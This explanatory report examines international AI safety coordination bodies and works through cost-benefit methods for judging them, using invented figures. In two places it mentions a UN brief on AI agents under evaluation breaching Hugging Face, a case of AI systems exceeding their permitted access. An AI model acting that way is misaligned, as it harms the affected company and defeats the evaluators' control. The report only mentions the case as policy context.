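# Weighing the costs and benefits of international AI safety coordination bodies

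## What the coordination bodies are and what they do

An international coordination body for AI safety is a standing arrangement through which several governments align their work on preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It may have a treaty, a secretariat and a budget, or none of these. Most of today's bodies were created after November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first global AI summit at Bletchley Park. Between them, they exchange methods for testing AI, assess the science, hold political discussions, and set voluntary standards. None of them can order a company to change a model or keep it off the market.

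### The Network and its member institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) exists to exchange methods, and most of its members are AI safety institutes. An AI safety institute is a government office whose technical staff test advanced AI models, for example to find out whether a model would help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that all three had a mandate for the safety of advanced systems and no regulatory powers. They did research, worked on standards and cooperated with other governments and with industry, and testing was part of all this work. The EU's AI Office, which represents the EU in the Network, has never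 fitted this description because it regulates. The UK's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) noted that this change also dropped the word "safety".

The Network began with the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which ten countries and the EU endorsed at the second AI summit on 21 May 2024. They declared a "shared ambition" to develop a network and listed possible next steps, from sharing information about models to monitoring safety incidents. Germany and Italy signed but did not become members. In September, the US government announced that Kenya would be the final member, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS.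 The Network still has the same ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called, launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with a mission statement that described its members as technical organisations. The members agreed to work on four areas: research, testing, guidance on interpreting test results, and wider participation in the science (Jackson, 2024). They also reviewed their first joint testing exercise, a trial in which several institutes test the same model by an agreed method and compare results.

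In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, hosted by CAISI, and confirmed the present name. The UK became Network Coordinator. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, officials attributed the change to the group's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. A list of agreed testing practices followed in February 2026. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members met in Seoul in July 2026 and marked the completion of their first best-practice guidance, written for outside organisations that test AI models. They plan to focus next on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

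The Network can choose what its members test together and what they publish, but it cannot bind them to follow its guidance. The members also do not all want the same thing from it. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

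How much the Network still coordinates is disputed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that its function has become "increasingly nominal" because the US withdrew from joint testing commitments. The US hosted the San Diego meeting and was still on the member list in July 2026, but neither fact shows whether it still runs tests with other members.

A more basic limit is that the Network's members have little to exchange methods about without access to models, and in autumn 2026 that access was a matter between two governments and a few companies. The US government asked OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading US developers, to withhold their newest models from the UK's institute, which coordinates the Network. By October the US had reversed course. In NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report, the UK's AI minister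 credited talks between ministers and technology executives at a summit with King Charles III.

### Scientific assessment

Two bodies review the research on AI for governments, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, helps to lead both.

Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a recurring review of the science with shorter updates between editions. The report informs governments but has no power to make decisions. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists a secretariat drawn from the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. AI Safety Asia (2026), which co-hosted the launch reception, described the 2026 edition's arrival at the New Delhi summit in February.

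He also co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate from the Philippines. The Panel's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets its membership at 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years, with no more than two from any one country. They write one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and thematic briefs when they see fit. Military AI is outside their mandate. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat. The United Nations states that the secretariat does not direct the science and that the Panel's findings need no UN approval.

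The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. They released a preliminary report on 1 July, and a fuller one is expected in 2027, according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. Their first brief came out on 21 September, and the UN announced it in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief is about the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating.

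*International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposals for new bodies, collects several old doubts about panels of this type. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which had almost two decades of earlier multilateral assessments to build on. AI has no comparable history of assessments, and a panel might divide researchers rather than unite them where the evidence is thin. The UN Panel's answer, according to Ressa in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), was to require broad scientific consensus before including a finding. That probably reduces the arguments, but it also makes the newest and most contested results the most likely to be missing.

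### Political discussion

The resolution that created the UN Panel also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the UN Dialogue), a yearly meeting of up to two days that alternates between Geneva and New York. Every UN member state can take part, alongside companies, academics and civil society groups. The Panel presents its report there, and two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary. The first full session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Two UN agencies, ITU (telecommunications) and UNESCO (education, science and culture), coordinated the secretariat.

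The Dialogue has no power to regulate or enforce. It will come closest to making a decision in 2027, when the co-chairs of its second session are to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. The General Assembly may also decide that year whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue under their current terms.

Participants want more than safety from the UN Global Dialogue. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Most groups ranked safety first. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack computing power and skills.

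The AI summits are looser still. Each host government sets the direction of its summit, so the emphasis changes with the host. After Bletchley Park, summits took place in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The next will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026), and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. Leaders can issue a statement at a summit, but any of them can decline to sign it, as the UK and the US did in Paris. A summit may also lead to another body. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026), who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, called the Network "one of the most tangible policy innovations" of the series.

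### Standard-setting

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly high-income countries with a permanent staff, adopted AI principles in 2019. In 2024 it combined its AI work with that of the Global Partnership on AI. The Partnership's history is relevant to the UN Panel. France and Canada first conceived the Partnership in 2018 as an "Intergovernmental Panel on AI", modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but it became a different kind of body.

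The Group of Seven (G7), a club of large advanced economies, began its Hiroshima Process on AI under Japan's presidency in 2023. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The governments at the second summit backed the code in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024). Clubs of this size can often move faster than a global forum because their members already agree on a good deal, but they leave everyone else out. Finlay complained that the G7 meeting of June 2026 put leaders and technology executives at one table "with the rest of the world looking on".

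The UK plans to make "a single set of global principles and standards" for the most advanced AI the main focus of its G20 presidency, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. No existing coordination body sets containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and keeps a register of serious incidents. On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists, including Bengio, called for an international body to do both, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), citing Reuters.

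### What each function costs and yields

A coordination body's function determines who does the work and who can use the result, and these largely determine where to look for costs and benefits.

| Function | Bodies | Main costs to expect | Main gains to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of methods | The Network | Evaluators' working hours, computing for joint tests | Comparable results, less duplicated work, contacts between institutes |
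| Scientific assessment | UN Panel, International AI Safety Report | Researchers' writing and reviewing time, a secretariat | Evidence for governments that cannot test models themselves |
| Political discussion | UN Dialogue, AI summits, G7 meetings | Venues, travel, the time of ministers and diplomats | Shared positions, a hearing for countries without an AI industry |
| Standard-setting | OECD, G7 code of conduct | Long negotiation, compliance work inside companies | Similar expectations across countries, if companies and regulators adopt them |

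The people who write the Network's guidance would otherwise be testing models, so its main drawback is likely to be the time it takes from that work, and its benefits should appear first inside the institutes. A scientific report costs about the same to write whether ten governments read it or 193, so readership is the main thing to track. A political meeting gets more expensive with every delegation and achieves little until at least one government changes its position. A standard achieves almost nothing until someone outside the group that wrote it adopts it. Because these bodies do different work, it would make no sense to fault the UN Dialogue for lacking test methods or the Network for not producing a treaty.

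### Five terms, and the problem

Judging these bodies requires a few terms from evaluation and economics. Suppose five villages each have a volunteer fire brigade, and the crews spend one evening a month drilling together and writing a shared guide to radio calls. The guide is an *output*. An *outcome* is a change that results from it, such as crews reaching a fire sooner. The crews also learn each other's names and which village owns the long ladder. That is a *process benefit*, and it would remain even if everyone lost the guide. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the meetings. Two of the villages might have drilled together anyway, for example. The *opportunity cost* is the value of the best other use of those evenings, such as repairing the pumps.

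AI Safety Asia argues that joint testing builds trust, and that this trust lets regulators "pick up the phone" in a crisis, but it offers no measurement of this process benefit. *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026) announced that the Canadian and Korean institutes had agreed to exchange information on risks, tools and evaluations. They signed the agreement in July 2026, the month of the Seoul meeting. Two members can evidently arrange an exchange of methods without going through the Network, but it is much harder to know whether they would have got that far without years of meeting in it.

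Such bodies are hard to judge because their costs are more certain than their benefits and come first. Switzerland plans to spend nearly six million francs on the Geneva summit, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a figure that was public ten months before the event. The record of costs is still incomplete. The General Assembly asked for secretariat support for the UN Panel and the UN Dialogue "within existing resources", so some of the staff time is counted in the budgets of other UN offices. Governments also rarely record the hours their experts give to working groups.

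Benefits are harder to track than costs because they spread over many countries, may take years to arrive, and often nobody records them. For example, if guidance that the Network finished in 2026 helps an evaluator in Nairobi avoid a faulty test in 2028, that benefit won't appear in any accounts.

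## Setting the question: costs and gains for whom, and compared with what

An evaluator must first decide whose costs and gains to include, how many years to cover, and what to compare the body with. Two people who agree on every figure can still reach opposite conclusions if they make these decisions differently.

### Whose costs and gains

Whether a coordination body appears worthwhile can depend on whose costs and gains the evaluator counts, as a hypothetical network of ten institutes with assumed figures shows. The network costs its members £3 million a year and brings them gains worth £5 million. Each of the two large members contributes £900,000, mostly in staff time, and gains only £700,000 because it already knows most of what the others could teach it. Each of the eight small members contributes £150,000 and gains £450,000. The network as a whole has a net gain of £2 million a year,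 but each large member loses £200,000.

An auditor in one of the large countries, counting only that country's money, would recommend leaving, while an evaluator working for all ten members would recommend staying, perhaps with a new split of the bill. Both can be right, but the network may not survive if the large country leaves. The political scientist Robert Keohane, in *After Hegemony*, saw this risk in arrangements for sharing research. Weak states have more reason to join than strong ones but less reason to spend money on research themselves, and the arrangement fails without the strong states.

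An evaluator can also count everyone the body affects. Institutes outside the invented network could use its guidance for free, which would add to the gains. But *The Demand for International Regimes* (Keohane 1982) warns that the costs to outsiders may outweigh the benefits to members, and that governments form some arrangements, such as cartels, to impose those costs. With AI, a milder version seems more likely, in which members adopt a testing standard that suits their own companies and is expensive for companies elsewhere.

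### How governments value the same body

Real governments disagree at least as much as the members of the invented network. When the UN General Assembly appointed the UN Panel in February 2026, the US asked for a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 countries voted in favour, only the US and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The US representative called the Panel and the UN Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Uruguay, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, wanted developing countries to have a fair part in shaping AI governance.

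The vote is weak evidence of the Panel's value. A government could vote yes without committing any new money, and Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because it objected to the expert Russia had nominated. The speeches are more useful because they show what each government would count as a cost or a gain. For the Group of 77, taking part in the discussions is a gain in itself. The US objected to the UN working on this subject at all, so even an excellent report might not change its position.

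The US takes a different view of the Network. NIST wrote on 13 February 2026 that CAISI, the US institute, would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions, as well as for sound measurement science. It added that the members' early consensus on testing reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including draft guidance then open for public comment. An American evaluator could reasonably count this as a gain, since US companies might encounter familiar testing methods abroad. Another member might have to rewrite its tests to match, and would count that part of the consensus as a cost.

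### When another link is worth its cost

When governments link their work, they gain *linkage benefits*, which are things they could not get separately, such as comparable test results. They also incur *linkage costs*, which are meetings, negotiation, and some loss of freedom to act alone. A simple rule from economic reasoning about international structures is that a further link is worth forming as long as its extra benefit exceeds its extra cost.

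Each addition to the network should be judged by its extra gains and extra costs. Suppose an eleventh institute asks to join the invented network, and its membership would bring everyone combined gains of £200,000 a year but cost £250,000 in additional testing and slower decisions. The members should decline, even though their network is £2 million ahead overall. The same test applies to a second joint testing exercise each year, or a fourth meeting. An evaluator who looks only at the total would approve all of these additions, even if their costs exceeded their gains.

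Bodies can easily grow past this point, because each new member makes them look more important. Indian officials expected 250,000 people at the 2026 summit in New Delhi. *Do AI summits work?* (2026), a comment from the London policy institute Chatham House, predicted that the summit would produce useful conversations but no meaningful governance agreement, partly because the platform was too crowded.

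### Why members pay too little

Even when a body is clearly worthwhile, its members tend to underfund it. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) explained in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* that when one member pays for a shared good, such as defence against a common enemy, the others benefit too. Each government therefore contributes only until the next unit costs as much as it is worth to that government. The best level for the group is higher, where the next unit costs as much as it is worth to all the members combined.

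In the invented network, suppose another hour of work on the shared guide costs £100 and is worth £40 to each of the ten members. Together they would gain £400, but no institute will spend £100 to gain £40 for itself. If the hour is instead worth £120 to one large member, that member will do the work and the others need not contribute. Olson and Zeckhauser used two imaginary allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, to show that the larger one may end up providing everything. The result is less extreme when the model accounts for how much each ally has already given up for defence, but the larger ally still pays more than its share.

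They tested this on NATO's figures for 1964. The US spent 9.0% of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across the 14 countries, the correlation between economic size and the share spent on defence was 0.49. Portugal was an exception, with the second-smallest economy but the second-highest share, 7.7%, while it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. A member with private reasons to spend will contribute more, and the alliance may benefit as a by-product.

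Later work is mixed. Chen and Zeckhauser found that larger nations also made proportionally larger pledges at the Paris climate conference. Thompson reviewed the evidence against the original argument and wrote that, more than twenty years on, the meaning of the "free riding" charge was still very much in doubt.

A small budget does not prove that members see little value in a body, because each may be waiting for the others to pay. CAISI's talk of US interests is also less worrying than it sounds, since a member that expects private gains has a reason to keep contributing. As a remedy, Olson and Zeckhauser proposed that members share the cost of each additional unit of the shared good in proportion to what they gain from it.

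### How many years to count

A review that covers only a short period can make a body look like a waste of money, because members pay to set it up before they can use it. Keohane argued that setting up an international regime, meaning the shared rules and procedures through which governments handle an issue, makes later agreements cheaper than they would be without one. Once governments have settled the rules and have a place to meet, they no longer need to negotiate these each time a new problem comes up.

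A coordination body saves money once the number of agreements negotiated inside it exceeds *F* ÷ (*a* − *m*), where *F* is the cost of setting up the body, *a* is the cost of negotiating an agreement from scratch, and *m* is the cost of negotiating one inside the body. If setting up the body costs £2 million, a separate agreement costs £500,000 and one inside the body costs £100,000, the body breaks even at five agreements. At one agreement a year, a review after three years would show a net loss of £800,000, while a review after ten years would show a net saving of £2 million.

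This argument only works if governments want further agreements, because a body that helps its members reach one agreement in ten years saves them little. Keohane thought regimes did well where states shared some interests, but he denied that regimes necessarily made the world as a whole better off.

The right period also depends on whether governments are deciding to create a body or to keep one. The set-up cost should count when they decide whether to create it, but not when they decide whether to continue it, because the money has already been spent. Governments may have to decide in 2027 whether to continue the UN Panel, although its first members serve until February 2029. By then the Panel will have finished most of its start-up work and perhaps one full report. A review that early should give more weight to the expected costs and benefits of the next two years than to those of the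 first year.

### Compared with what

The choice of alternative can reverse the verdict on a network. Four are worth considering, and each has its own complications.

**No cooperation** is the easiest comparison for a coordination body to pass, and evaluators often make it easier still by assuming that nothing would happen without the body. Institutes would still read each other's published work and improve their own tests. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) describes a similar problem in environmental policy. The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 required European countries to cut sulphur emissions by 30% from their 1980 levels. Most signatories had already made the cut, or nearly made it, when they adopted the protocol, so crediting the treaty with the whole 30% would greatly overstate its effect.

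**Bilateral agreements** let governments work with only the partners they need, as Canada and South Korea did in July 2026. Ten institutes would need 45 agreements to connect every pair, but they might get most of the benefit from a few. But separate agreements can lead to different testing methods, so one pair's results may not be comparable with another's. Small institutes may also struggle to find a partner, because they have less to offer.

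**Giving the task to an existing body** avoids most of the set-up cost. In a submission to the UN, *How the UN Can Play a Constructive but Limited Role*, Nabil (2025) urged it to build on its existing agencies and not to duplicate the work of the OECD and others. He still saw a use for the UN Dialogue as a neutral forum, especially for smaller developing countries that other AI discussions tend to leave out. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) also preferred strengthening existing institutions. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described four possible types of AI body but left open whether governments should create new ones or adapt old ones. But an existing body already has its own members and priorities, and AI testing may rank low among those priorities.

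**Spending the same money at home** is often the hardest alternative for a coordination body to outperform. The UK committed £100 million over two years to its institute in 2023, according to Chatham House, so a contribution of £900,000 a year would be less than 2% of a budget that size. But the institute would also give up some of its best evaluators' time.

Whether spending at home can replace cooperation depends on the problem. Arce and Sandler distinguish between goods that depend on the best effort and goods that depend on the weakest. A vaccine is the first kind, because one successful laboratory can help everyone. A better test for dangerous AI capabilities is similar, because once one institute publishes it, the others can use it. A dike around an island is the second kind, because its lowest stretch determines how safe everyone is. Keeping stolen AI models out of criminal hands is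 closer to this, because thieves can go to the country with the poorest security. Spending more at home does little for a country whose main danger comes from a neighbour's weak defences. Most real cases fall between the two, where second-best efforts add something and the weakest efforts matter most but don't alone decide the outcome.

The table compares the invented network, whose gains exceed its costs by £2 million a year, with each of the four alternatives. All figures are assumptions, in millions of pounds a year.

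| Alternative | Cost | Gains | Gains minus cost | Network's lead over it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2.0 |
| Bilateral agreements | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 | +0.8 |
| Same task in an existing body | 2.0 | 3.8 | 1.8 | +0.2 |
| Same money spent at home | 3.0 | 5.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

The network's supporters could choose the first row and its critics the last, and both would be using honest figures. An evaluator should compare the network with the best alternative that its members could realistically adopt. If finance ministries would take back any money the network released, for instance, members could not spend it at home. The best alternative can also differ between members. A large institute could build a small team with its £900,000, while £150,000 might pay for only one or two evaluators, who would have nobody to learn from.

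### Is a body worth having before a crisis?

All these comparisons assume that governments can achieve something useful together now. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt this in the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*. They argue that the US and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation, and that international institutions lack technical skill and enforcement power. They think rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too severe to ignore, for example after an AI failure freezes financial markets.

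If they are right, a body that exists before the crisis would still add a lot, Wilkinson and colleagues conclude. A crisis gives governments a short period in which they are willing to act, and they will probably use whatever institutions and expertise they already have.

Chatham House bases this on three earlier crises. Governments responded to the 2008 financial crash through central banks, finance ministries and the G20, and built the Financial Stability Board out of an existing forum. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. The UK's new National Cyber Security Centre had enough technical credibility to coordinate the national response, but little international governance followed because no institution had the authority or a plan. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization lacked enforcement powers and governments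 mostly acted on their own.

The pandemic fits the argument poorly, because an international body already existed and did not help enough. We also cannot tell from three cases how any of these crises would have gone with more or less preparation. And governments do sometimes create such bodies after a crisis. Keohane cites the International Energy Agency, which grew out of a sudden and severe one.

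Chatham House attributes the response to the 2008 financial crash to four conditions. The crash hurt all the major economies, its causes were well understood, capable institutions existed, and a few officials had the authority to act quickly. An AI coordination body could provide the institution and help explain the causes of an AI crisis, but it could not ensure that the harm fell equally on the US and China or give anyone the authority to act quickly.

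Readiness could still change the result when the comparison is close. The invented network comes out £500,000 a year worse than spending at home. If a serious international incident has a one-in-fifty chance of occurring each year, the network would have to save its members £25 million per incident to make up the difference. A saving of that size is possible, since WannaCry cost the UK's health service alone £92 million. But it can't be assumed, because an independent researcher stopped WannaCry from spreading by buying a domain name. Home spending also improves readiness, so the comparison should count only the extra readiness from the network's international links.

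Readiness is therefore a benefit, but creating a body is not enough to provide it. Wilkinson and colleagues want AI institutes to have formal crisis-response mandates, treaties drafted in advance and private channels between governments. Crisis response was not among the four areas of work that the Network's members agreed on in 2024, so calling readiness its main value would, for now, be an overstatement. The UN Panel has demonstrated slightly more readiness, as it could publish a brief on the Hugging Face breach in September 2026 partly because its experts were already in place.

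## Counting money and working hours

Each of these comparisons needs a cost figure. The easiest one to find is the coordination body's own budget, if it has one, but that figure is usually too low because it covers only a secretariat and perhaps some travel. Member governments pay most of the other people who work on the body, and rarely record the hours those people spend on it. An evaluator therefore has to build a *cost ledger*, a list of everything the body uses in a year, measured in working days and money, no matter who pays for it.

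### Building the ledger

Most of the ledger records people's time. Secretariat staff organise the work, while liaison staff in each member government answer the secretariat's messages and collect their colleagues' comments on drafts. Experts prepare papers, attend meetings and follow up afterwards. The evaluator should ask about all three, because a two-day meeting can easily take an expert a week. The evaluator then multiplies the days on each line by a daily rate that covers salary, pensions, office space and management.

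The remaining costs are for travel, venues, interpretation, translation, and computing for joint testing exercises. Each line should also record who pays, so that anyone can add up the costs for one country or for all of them.

The count should include only the work that coordination adds. If an institute would have tested a model anyway, testing it jointly adds the time its staff spend agreeing on a method and comparing results.

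One-off set-up costs go on a separate page, so that an evaluator can leave them out when judging whether to keep an existing body. A large organisation incurs these costs repeatedly. The UN Secretariat served more than 240 intergovernmental bodies in 2025, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review* (2025). Over about a decade, governments had created more than 60 such bodies and discontinued more than 50, and opening and closing them required work beyond the usual meeting services.

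### A ledger for ten institutes

Suppose the ten institutes in the invented network together have 250 staff and budgets of $100 million. A staff-year is 220 working days and costs $200,000, or about $909 a day. Every figure in the table is an assumption.

| Item | Basis | Staff-years | Cost | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liaison staff | One person per member, full time | 10.0 | $2.00m | Each member |
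| Secretariat | Five people, full time | 5.0 | $1.00m | Common fund |
| Experts at meetings | Two meetings, 40 further experts, five days each | 1.8 | $0.36m | Each member |
| Travel | 80 trips at $3,000 | – | $0.24m | Each member |
| Joint test, staff | Evaluators from the ten institutes | 5.0 | $1.00m | Each member |
| Joint test, computing | Running the models | – | $0.20m | Each member |
| **Total** | | **21.8** | **$4.80m** | |

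The network costs $4.8 million in total, but the secretariat's accounts show only $1 million of it. Travel and computing receipts account for another $440,000. The remaining $3.36 million, or 70% of the total, is staff time on the institutes' own payrolls, which don't identify it as spending on the network.

The network takes 5% of the institutes' money but 9% of their staff. The shares differ because salaries make up about 91% of coordination costs but only half of the institutes' total spending. A finance ministry could consider the cost negligible, while the head of testing would notice the loss of staff every week.

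The invented institutes are about the size of real ones in 2024. CSIS found that most had annual budgets of around $10 million and that the more established ones had 20 to 30 staff. The UK's budget was far larger, at about £50 million, and the EU's AI safety unit was likely to have about 50 people. Canada had pledged C$50 million over an unspecified period. An appraisal of the Network today would need newer figures.

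Coordination takes up a much larger share of a small institute's staff, because a small institute needs a liaison officer as much as a large one does. If the ten members shared the work equally, each would contribute 2.2 staff-years, which is 9% of the staff at an institute with 25 people and 22% at one with ten.

The itemised total is also higher than the round £3 million a year assumed in the earlier comparisons. At $1.30 to the pound, $4.8 million is £3.7 million. If the gains stay at £5 million, the network's net gain falls from £2 million to £1.3 million. That is £500,000 less than the net gain from giving the same task to an existing body, whereas the earlier figure was £200,000 more. This doesn't justify closing the network until the existing body's costs have been itemised too, because the £2 million assumed for them was also a round figure.

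### Checking the assumed prices

UN budget papers are a good check on these prices, because officials must estimate the cost of new tasks before governments vote on the money. *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024), from the UN Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, reviewed proposals for carrying out the Pact for the Future, the agreement that led to the UN Panel and the UN Dialogue. The proposals included 16 posts in a new Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, at about $196,000 each in 2026, and 22 posts in diplomacy and mediation, at about $206,000 each. The assumed $200,000 lies between these figures, though an experienced AI evaluator may well cost more than the average UN official.

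The assumed $3,000 per trip is a little low. The same proposals included 48 trips to a working group on data governance, at about $3,270 each, and 30 trips by members of an expert group, at about $4,440 each. At the higher price, the invented network's travel would cost $355,000, raising the total by just over 2%.

The table leaves out hosting and translation because it assumes that members lend their own meeting rooms and work in English. The data working group's budget included $20,000 for interpretation, room hire and similar costs at its yearly session. Officials estimated that issuing an 8,500-word document in the six UN languages would cost $24,500. Two such sessions and one such document would add $64,500 to the total, or a little over 1%.

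Errors in counting time change the total much more. If the experts' five days cover only the meetings, and each expert spends another five days on preparation and follow-up, the cost rises by $364,000, which is more than the whole travel bill at either price. An evaluator with limited time should look for uncounted working hours and check only a few receipts.

A ledger can also count the same working days twice. The 40 experts in the table do not include the ten liaison staff. If they did, the ledger would count 100 days of the liaison staff's time twice and overstate the cost by $91,000, though their plane tickets would still count. The simplest safeguard is to list people by name and check that nobody's entries add up to more than 220 days.

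Money can also be counted twice. If members' subscriptions fund the secretariat, the ledger should include the subscriptions or the secretariat's salaries, but not both. Staff assessment, a charge on UN salaries that returns to the UN as income, is a less obvious case. In the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), the Secretary-General estimated that issuing a 50,000-word report on military AI in six languages would cost $143,800 for documentation, plus $17,300 in staff assessment. The figure to use is $143,800 rather than the $161,100 total.

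### Finding hours that nobody recorded

The data working group's budget is a small example of how much a budget can leave out. The proposal was for $396,700 a year: $219,800 for one economic affairs officer, $156,900 for the 48 trips from developing countries, and $20,000 for meeting costs. It included nothing for the time of the 48 people travelling. If each of them gives five days a year, their 240 days are worth $218,000, nearly as much as the amount budgeted for the officer.

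Diplomats know about such costs even when no budget includes them. When UN budget talks ran for five weeks instead of four, the EU's representative complained that the extra week had come "at considerable cost for the Organization and for ourselves", according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Concludes Resumed Session amidst Concerns Over Working Methods, Meagre Results*.

Time sheets are the best way to record these hours if each institute creates a code for the body before the work starts. The code has to be specific to that body, because one official may deal with the Network, the OECD and the G7 in the same afternoon. Even good time sheets miss some work, since few people log a ten-minute email.

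Where nobody kept time sheets, calendars are a fair substitute. The evaluator searches for meetings about the body and multiplies the length of each by the number of people who attended. This leaves out preparation, so a few staff should keep a diary for two weeks to measure it. Suppose the calendars contain 600 person-hours of meetings over three months, and staff record an hour and a half of other work for every hour in a meeting. The total is 1,500 hours, or 188 eight-hour days, at a cost of about $170,000.

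Surveys are cheaper but less reliable. People forget, and someone who resents the work may remember more of it than someone whose job depends on it. Asking about last week gets better answers than asking about last year. If the evaluator has calendars for some of the people surveyed, the difference between their calendars and their answers gives a rough correction for everyone else.

Outsiders usually have none of these records, but they can make an estimate from public information. Governments worked through six texts (an outline paper, a first draft and four revisions) between February and July 2025, before the General Assembly created the UN Panel and the UN Dialogue, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), a summary by a civil society project on digital governance. If 60 delegations each spent three working days on each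 text, the total was 1,080 days, worth nearly $1 million. The number of delegations and the days per text are guesses, but a few phone calls to delegations would improve them.

Choosing the Panel's members also took time. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that two UN agencies and the new technology office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. At half an hour per candidate, the review would have taken 163 working days and cost about $148,000. If every candidate spent two hours applying, the applications took four times as long as the review, and nearly all of that time was spent by people who were not selected.

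The largest unknown is how much time the 40 members spent. Maria Ressa, the co-chair, said at the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General* that they wrote their preliminary report in about a month and a half, or roughly 30 working days. The report took 400 person-days, worth $364,000, if they gave it a third of their time, and 1,200 person-days, worth $1.1 million, if they worked on it full time. The ledger should show that range until someone asks the members how long they spent.

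A similar calculation for the International AI Safety Report could start from its list of contributors. If 100 contributors each gave five days, their time would be worth $455,000, not including the cost of editing and design.

### What "within existing resources" does to the visible cost

The UN often estimates the cost of new work before governments approve it. Before the General Assembly voted on the military AI report, governments could see that it would cost $143,800. The Secretary-General asked for this as new money because his staff could not find any existing activity to end, postpone or cut back.

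The 8,500-word document cost the same per word, about $2.88 for all six languages. In that case, however, the UN Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions thought the conference department should be able to do the work "within existing resources", and it recommended removing the $24,500 from the budget. Translators would still have to translate the document, but the budget would no longer list the cost separately.

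The UN General Assembly used the same phrase for the secretariat support of both the UN Panel and the UN Dialogue. It asked the Secretary-General to draw on staff across the UN system and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily. A secretariat assembled this way needs no new budget line, so its visible cost is close to zero.

Guterres says in *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* that the technology office, ITU and UNESCO all supply staff to the Panel's secretariat. If each lent two people full time, the secretariat would use six staff-years annually, worth $1.2 million. For the Dialogue, Guterres's own office joined the other three. An evaluator would have to ask each organisation how many days its staff gave.

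The technology office had already tried to get more staff. In late 2024, Guterres proposed giving it $2,691,700 for 2025 and $3,436,900 for 2026. The first figure was lower partly because it assumed the new posts would be vacant half the time, so the second is a better guide to the running cost. The money would have paid for ten new posts and six existing ones that were funded by donations. The budget committee supported moving the six to the regular budget but advised against all ten new posts "at this stage". It wanted a clearer account of how the office would fit in with the UN's other coordinating bodies.

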